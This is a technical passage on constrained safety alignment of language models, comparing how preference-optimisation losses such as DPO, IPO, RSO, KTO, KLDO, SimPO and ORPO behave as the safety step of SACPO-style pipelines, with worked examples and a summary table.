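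Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best safe one if training can produce any distribution. For neural networks, they prove that it converges to within some distance of the solution, which depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The theorems assume the Slater condition, bounded scores and a reference policy that gives every response at least a minimum probability.

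With the theorem's example settings, the method would be slow at the penalty weights that developers use. With one constraint and scores of up to 2 in absolute value, as in the medical example, η is 6. At β = 0.1, each update then covers 1.6% of the distance to the tilted policy, and each round requires two updates. Like Safe RLHF, the method needs reward and safety models as well as the policy.

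### Averaging weights instead

P-SACPO, the model-merging variant of SACPO, avoids the search for λ during training. The developer trains a reward-aligned model and a safety-aligned one, then takes a weighted average of their parameters. Changing the proportions changes the balance between helpfulness and safety without another training run.

The tilted policy helps to explain why this might work. Suppose the second model is the exact safety step for a multiplier λ̄ that is larger than necessary. Mixing the two policies geometrically, with weight q on the safer one, gives

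π_r^(1−q) × π_λ̄^q, which is proportional to π_ref exp( (r + qλ̄g)/β ).

This is exactly the best policy for the multiplier qλ̄. For the medical question at β = 1, a model trained with λ̄ = 2 has an average safety of 0.50, and mixing it with the reward-aligned model at q = 0.53 gives the best safe policy. A developer could train once with a high λ̄ and then find q by testing a few mixtures.

However, P-SACPO averages the network's parameters, while the formula averages log-probabilities. The two agree only if log-probabilities change linearly with the parameters, up to a constant for each prompt. This may be roughly true when both models are close to a common starting point, but not in general. So neither SACPO's theorems nor the dual function guarantees that a merged model meets the threshold, and the developer has to measure its safety directly.

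In tests by Du and colleagues on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the released P-SACPO model still did about as well as PD-DPO with fixed λ, both when the Safe RLHF models scored the responses and when GPT-4 judged them. P-SACPO also did better than the ordinary SACPO model against PD-DPO with λ = 3, which GPT-4 rated above SACPO but not above P-SACPO. These tests cover only one merged model at one setting, and GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful on these safety-related prompts.

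## Which methods can serve as the building block

SACPO's theorem and the search for λ both assume that the safety step ends at one particular policy, the reward-aligned policy π_r multiplied by exp(λg/β) and renormalised. Wachi and colleagues write that any loss derived from the tilted-policy formula will reach this policy, and give IPO and KTO as examples. Their experiments used only DPO and KTO, so they don't test the claim for IPO. IPO, RSO and KTO behave quite differently in a constrained pipeline, though Winata and colleagues list them together as offline methods, which could suggest that they are interchangeable.

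### Five requirements

Call the reference policy of the safety step π_old and its penalty weight w. Working backwards from the stepwise theorem, a loss is suitable for this step if it meets five requirements:

1. Its population optimum is a tilted version of its reference, proportional to π_old exp(s/w) for some score s.
2. The score s is g, the quantity that the constraint averages, up to a constant for each prompt.
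3. The developer can choose any reference policy, including a model that another method trained.
4. The developer can set w to β/λ.
5. The optimum stays finite when every recorded judgement goes the same way.

This list is derived here, not taken from a paper. The requirements can be looser for the reward step, because any model that gives every response a positive probability is the exact optimum for some reward. All five matter in that step only if the developer wants that reward to be the r that judges expressed.

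### DPO and one-sided data

DPO meets the first four requirements if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs cover every response. If judges don't follow the model, the steps still combine correctly, but DPO tilts π_r by the best-fitting safety score, if one exists. The pipeline then constrains the average of that score, and the score depends on the pairs in the dataset.

DPO fails the fifth requirement, and the consequences differ between the two steps. If the risky answer A wins every helpfulness comparison in the medical example, while the careful answer B and the refusal C tie, the exact optimum of the reward step is (1, 0, 0) at any β. No safety step can then make B or C possible again, because tilting multiplies their probabilities, which are zero. Average safety therefore stays at −1 for any λ.

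Real training stops earlier, so the other responses keep some probability, but too little. If training stops when A leads both of them by 5 in implicit reward, an exact safety step can still raise average safety to 0 at β = 1, but it needs λ ≈ 2.88 instead of 1.06. The resulting policy is (0.46, 0.14, 0.39), while the best safe policy for the true rewards is (0.39, 0.43, 0.18). Both satisfy the constraint, but the first gives the careful answer two-thirds less probability, and most of the difference goes to refusals.

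In the safety step, λ no longer controls the trade-off when the data are one-sided. If A loses every safety comparison and B and C tie, DPO's optimum is (0, 0.80, 0.20) for every positive λ. This is the best policy under the much stricter requirement that every response be safe. SafeDPO uses this behaviour deliberately, but it is not what a developer asked for if they required safety only on average.

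The number of training steps then controls the size of the log-ratio margin, which λ should control. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts the margin for a single pair of responses on which all judges agree, with β = 1. When the learning rate times the number of steps is 10, the margin reaches 2.2 with λ = 1 but only 1.2 with λ = 4, because raising λ lowers the penalty weight, which also shrinks the gradient. After a run 100 times longer, the margin is 6.9 with λ = 1 and 16.3 with λ = 4. Raising λ can therefore make a short run less safe. Optimisers that rescale the gradient may avoid this reversal, but the margin still does not converge to a finite value.

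### IPO constrains a win rate

IPO solves that problem by bounding the margin. With the one-sided helpfulness data above, μ = π_ref and β = 0.25, an IPO reward step gives (0.88, 0.07, 0.05). An exact safety step can then reach the threshold, at (0.44, 0.25, 0.31).

As a safety step, IPO takes π_r as its reference and moves the margin of each recorded winner towards λ/(2β). If the compared responses are independent draws from a fixed μ, its optimum follows directly from the one that Azar and colleagues proved:

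π is proportional to π_r exp( λu_g/β ),

where u_g(y) is the probability that a judge calls y safer than a response drawn from μ. The support condition now applies to π_r, so the safety data must cover every response that the reward-aligned model can give.

This optimum meets every requirement except the second. If the reward step used DPO, the final policy maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to

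E[ u_g ] ≥ b′.

IPO thus solves a constrained problem exactly, but that problem constrains the average safety win rate against μ, with its own threshold b′. Wachi and colleagues' guarantee is for average g, so it does not apply here.

In the medical example with μ = π_ref, the safety win rates of A, B and C are 0.329, 0.634 and 0.727. Starting from π_r at β = 1, the two losses compare as follows:

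| Safety step | A | B | C | Average safety | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.66 | 39.8% |
| DPO, λ = 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 53.1% |
| IPO, λ = 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.55 | 42.0% |
| IPO, λ = 4.18 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 50.0% |
| IPO, λ = 5.28 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 53.1% |

A multiplier found for g is far too small for IPO, because differences in win rate are much smaller than differences in g. The developer therefore has to minimise a dual function with u_g and b′ in place of g and b. With the right multiplier, IPO gives almost the same policy as DPO, because the safety scores are close enough together that win rates are nearly proportional to them.

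The agreement disappears when one response is much more dangerous than the rest. Keep both thresholds and lower A's safety score from −1 to −10. Each row below shows the best policy under one requirement:

| Requirement | Share of A, g(A) = −1 | Share of A, g(A) = −10 | Average safety, g(A) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety at least 0 | 39% | 6% | 0 |
| Safety win rate at least 53.1% | 39% | 43% | −3.9 |

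The average-safety constraint nearly eliminates the more dangerous answer, A, whereas under the win-rate constraint A becomes slightly more common. Extra danger barely lowers A's win rate, because A can't lose more than all its comparisons. But it raises the win rates of B and C, because half of the responses they are compared with are A. The policy can therefore meet the threshold with fewer B and C responses.

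The threshold's meaning also depends on μ. If nearly all the compared responses are A, every policy has a safety win rate of at least 50%, even one that always gives A. If nearly all are refusals, only a policy that always refuses reaches 50%.

A win rate is still a reasonable requirement when the goal is comparative, such as being safer than the current model in 60% of comparisons. The developer can then use that model as μ and keep it fixed. A win rate also suits cases where harms are similar in severity, or where judges' preferences are cyclic and no score g exists, but it is a poor requirement for rare, severe harms. The developer can check a win rate with comparisons alone, whereas checking average g requires labels or a baseline to fix its zero. With 1,000 independent comparisons between the policy's responses and responses from μ, the standard error of the estimated win rate is about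 1.6 percentage points.

### Other choices of Ψ, and a moving μ

The general ΨPO objective combines in the same way for any fixed comparison distribution μ, because its optimum is a tilted policy. The constraint then applies to the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)), where p is the probability that judges consider y safer than y′. If Ψ is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the policy's average safety minus that of the comparison responses. A bounded Ψ keeps the optimum finite.

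ΨPO has no unbiased loss for single yes-or-no judgements unless Ψ is affine. A developer with a trained preference model can get around this by estimating the score u(y) from comparisons of y with samples from μ, randomly labelling y as preferred to y′ with probability σ(u(y) − u(y′)), and running DPO on the labels. DPO recovers u from those labels for the same reason that it recovers r + λg in MoCAN.

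Combining steps fails if μ moves with the policy. In online IPO, the reward step scores responses against the reward-aligned policy. Once the safety step has changed the policy, those scores no longer describe the opponent that a joint run would face. The medical example at β = 0.1 and λ = 1, with online IPO for both scores, shows the effect:

| Training | A | B | C | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
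| One joint step | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Reward, then safety | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Safety, then reward | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

The differences are modest here, but with b = 0 the order of the steps determines whether the policy passes. Drawing the safety pairs once from π_r avoids this problem because μ then stays fixed throughout the safety step. However, the meaning of the win-rate requirement then changes every time the developer retrains the reward step.

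### RSO's loss and its sampler

RSO's logistic loss has the same population optimum as DPO's, with γ as the penalty weight. RSO can therefore serve as a safety step if the developer replaces the reference with π_r, trains the ranking model on safety comparisons and sets γ = β/λ. If the reward step used β = 0.1, the default γ of 0.05 would imply λ = 2.

The labels have to be sampled from the ranking model's probabilities, because always recording the more likely answer would make the data one-sided again. The model never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so with sampled labels the population optimum is finite even where all the original judges agreed. Sampling one label per pair can still produce a one-sided dataset by chance, and weighting both outcomes by their probabilities avoids this.

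The hinge-norm loss ignores the size of the safety gaps. In the medical example with equal numbers of each pair, it separates A from B and B from C by the same amount, although the true safety gaps are 1.5 and 0.5. It can still reach an average safety of 0, but the resulting policy, (0.42, 0.32, 0.26), refuses 26% of the time instead of 18%. The loss stays finite on one-sided data, so it fails only because it uses the wrong score.

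RSO's sampler offers another route to the constrained optimum. Liu and colleagues designed it to draw from the reference policy tilted by a reward, and nothing in the method requires that reward to measure only helpfulness. With r + λg as the score, the probability of accepting a candidate from π_ref is

exp( ( r + λg − m )/β ),

where m is the highest value of r + λg. In the medical example at β = 1 and λ = 1.06, the sampler accepts A 55% of the time, B always and C 63% of the time. The accepted responses follow the best safe policy, (0.39, 0.43, 0.18), and the sampler accepts 70% of candidates overall. Starting from π_r and using only λg gives the same distribution, but the acceptance rate falls to 24% because most candidates are A.

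The developer can then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The population optimum of this training is the distribution that produced those responses. The loss needs no reference policy or penalty weight, but the method needs reward and safety models. It also requires applying the same acceptance rule to every candidate, which the published sampler does not do.

### Does KTO qualify?

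In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived their loss for single labelled responses from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss was therefore not derived from the tilted-policy formula, contrary to what Wachi and colleagues write. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduce β as a measure of risk aversion and contrast it with DPO's β, which comes from the KL penalty, but they expect the two to have similar effects in practice.

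Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, give a formula for KTO's optimum. Let R(y) be how common a response is among the desirable examples divided by how common it is among the undesirable ones. KTO multiplies the reference probability by

( (1 + sign(R − 1)) / (1 − sign(R − 1)) )^(1/β).

This factor is infinite when R is above 1 and zero when R is below 1. Haldar and colleagues write that the optimum approaches the reference policy as β grows, but their formula contradicts this for KTO, because raising zero or infinity to a finite power does not change it.

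The formula can't be complete either, because infinite factors don't give probabilities that sum to one. Imposing that condition gives a clearer picture. Suppose each response has its own logit, every label counts equally, and p(y) is the share of labels that call y desirable. Holding KTO's reference point fixed in the gradient, as Ethayarajh and colleagues do, training drives every response with p below one half to zero. The responses with p above one half settle where

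π(y) is proportional to μ(y) ( 2p(y) − 1 ) σ(z) ( 1 − σ(z) ),

where z is the implicit reward minus the reference point. The result depends on μ(y), the frequency of each response in the dataset, which a tilted policy would not.

In the medical example, let annotators call a response safe with probability σ(g), and let μ be π_ref. A KTO safety step from π_r at β = 1 then gives (0, 0.41, 0.59) with λ = 1 and (0, 0.44, 0.56) with λ = 10. Increasing λ leaves the risky answer's probability at zero and lowers average safety from 0.79 to 0.78. KTO therefore excludes responses that most annotators call unsafe, and λ has almost no effect on the trade-off.

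A theorem that Ethayarajh and colleagues present as an advantage of KTO points to the same incompatibility. If judges contradict one another and π_ref strongly favours the minority's choice, DPO's optimum still favours that choice. A KTO update raises the relative likelihood of the majority's choice. DPO's updates also do this at first, but they stop at a likelihood ratio that depends on π_ref. A safety step needs that dependence, because π_ref contains everything the reward step learned.

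Poor tuning is a likely reason KTO did badly as a safety step in the stepwise experiments. They used the same learning rate for KTO as for DPO, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxicity.

Haldar and colleagues' experiments are further evidence that KTO can suit safety training. They trained five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers to safe prompts and refusals of harmful ones, then tested them on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. KTO led to a lower attack success rate than DPO in four of the five models. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 3.3% with KTO and 21.2% with DPO. They trained in a single stage and used the same sentence for every refusal, so the experiments don't test KTO as a second step.

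### A better option for single labels

The same paper by Haldar and colleagues proposes KLDO, which also learns from single labels and looks more promising for stepwise training. Its loss is

−E[ r̂ ] over desirable examples + log E[ exp(r̂) ] over undesirable examples,

where r̂ is w times the log-ratio. According to their theorem, the optimum multiplies the reference by R^(1/w), which is a tilt by the score log R. If annotators call a response safe with probability σ(g) and all the responses come from one distribution μ, then R equals exp(g) times a constant, since μ cancels. So the score is g itself, and setting w = β/λ gives exactly the policy that the stepwise theorem requires.

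This argument is exact for one prompt, because adding a constant to r̂ leaves the loss unchanged. With many prompts, KLDO pools the undesirable examples inside one logarithm, so the constant must be the same for every prompt. The tilted policy generally needs a different constant for each prompt, so the result holds only approximately. BCO, another loss for single labels, has the same optimum in Haldar and colleagues' theorem. BCO subtracts a reference constant from r̂, and its optimum is an exact tilt only if that constant has the right value. Both losses also fail on one-sided labels, because R is infinite for a response that nobody marked unsafe.

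### Losses without a reference policy

SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) trains the model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a margin. ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines supervised training on the preferred response with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one. Neither loss contains a reference policy, so π_r cannot be substituted into either.

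Ethayarajh and colleagues built a version of KTO without a reference model by assuming that the reference gives every output the same probability. Similarly, when SimPO is used for a safety step, its population optimum is a uniform distribution tilted by safety, provided that responses have equal length and the margin is omitted. With an effective weight of β/λ and λ = 1.06, this gives (0.07, 0.34, 0.59) in the medical example, so the policy refuses 59% of the time. The refusal rate would be the same after any reward step, because π_r is only the starting point of training and doesn't affect the optimum. When lengths differ, dividing by the number of tokens also makes the strength of the tilt depend on length.

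ORPO's supervised term pulls the model towards the preferred responses in the safety dataset, which may also be unrelated to π_r. In practice, a short run with either loss would keep some of the starting model's helpfulness, but how much would depend on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the developer would have no λ to set.

A method's failure as a safety step is weak evidence about the quality of a model it trains in one stage. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, standard KTO solved 53.5%, reference-free KTO 47.5%, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%. A pipeline can also start with a model trained with SimPO or ORPO and use DPO or another suitable loss for the safety step.

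### The methods compared

The table applies the five requirements to the safety step, assuming that the pairs cover every response. For every method except IPO and ΨPO, the table also relies on g existing, either as a Bradley–Terry score or through the label model above.

| Method | Optimum tilts its reference | Score | Any reference | Weight can be β/λ | Finite on one-sided data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
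| DPO | yes | g | yes | yes | no | theorem of Wachi and colleagues; failure derived here |
| IPO, fixed μ | yes | safety win rate against μ | yes | yes | yes | optimum from Azar and colleagues; constraint derived here |
| Online IPO | only at a fixed point | win rate against the policy itself | yes | yes, but steps don't combine | yes | derived here |
| ΨPO, other Ψ | yes | average of Ψ against μ | yes | yes | if Ψ is bounded | derived here; no direct loss |
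| RSO, logistic, sampled labels | yes | g | yes | yes, through γ | yes, with model probabilities | derived here |
| RSO, hinge-norm | yes | order of safety, not size | yes | yes, through γ | yes | derived here |
| KTO | no | none | yes | yes, but with little effect | no | derived here; Wachi and colleagues claim that it qualifies |
| KLDO | yes, for one prompt | g | yes | yes | no | theorem of Haldar and colleagues; score derived here |
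| SimPO, ORPO | no reference | none | no | no | no | derived here |
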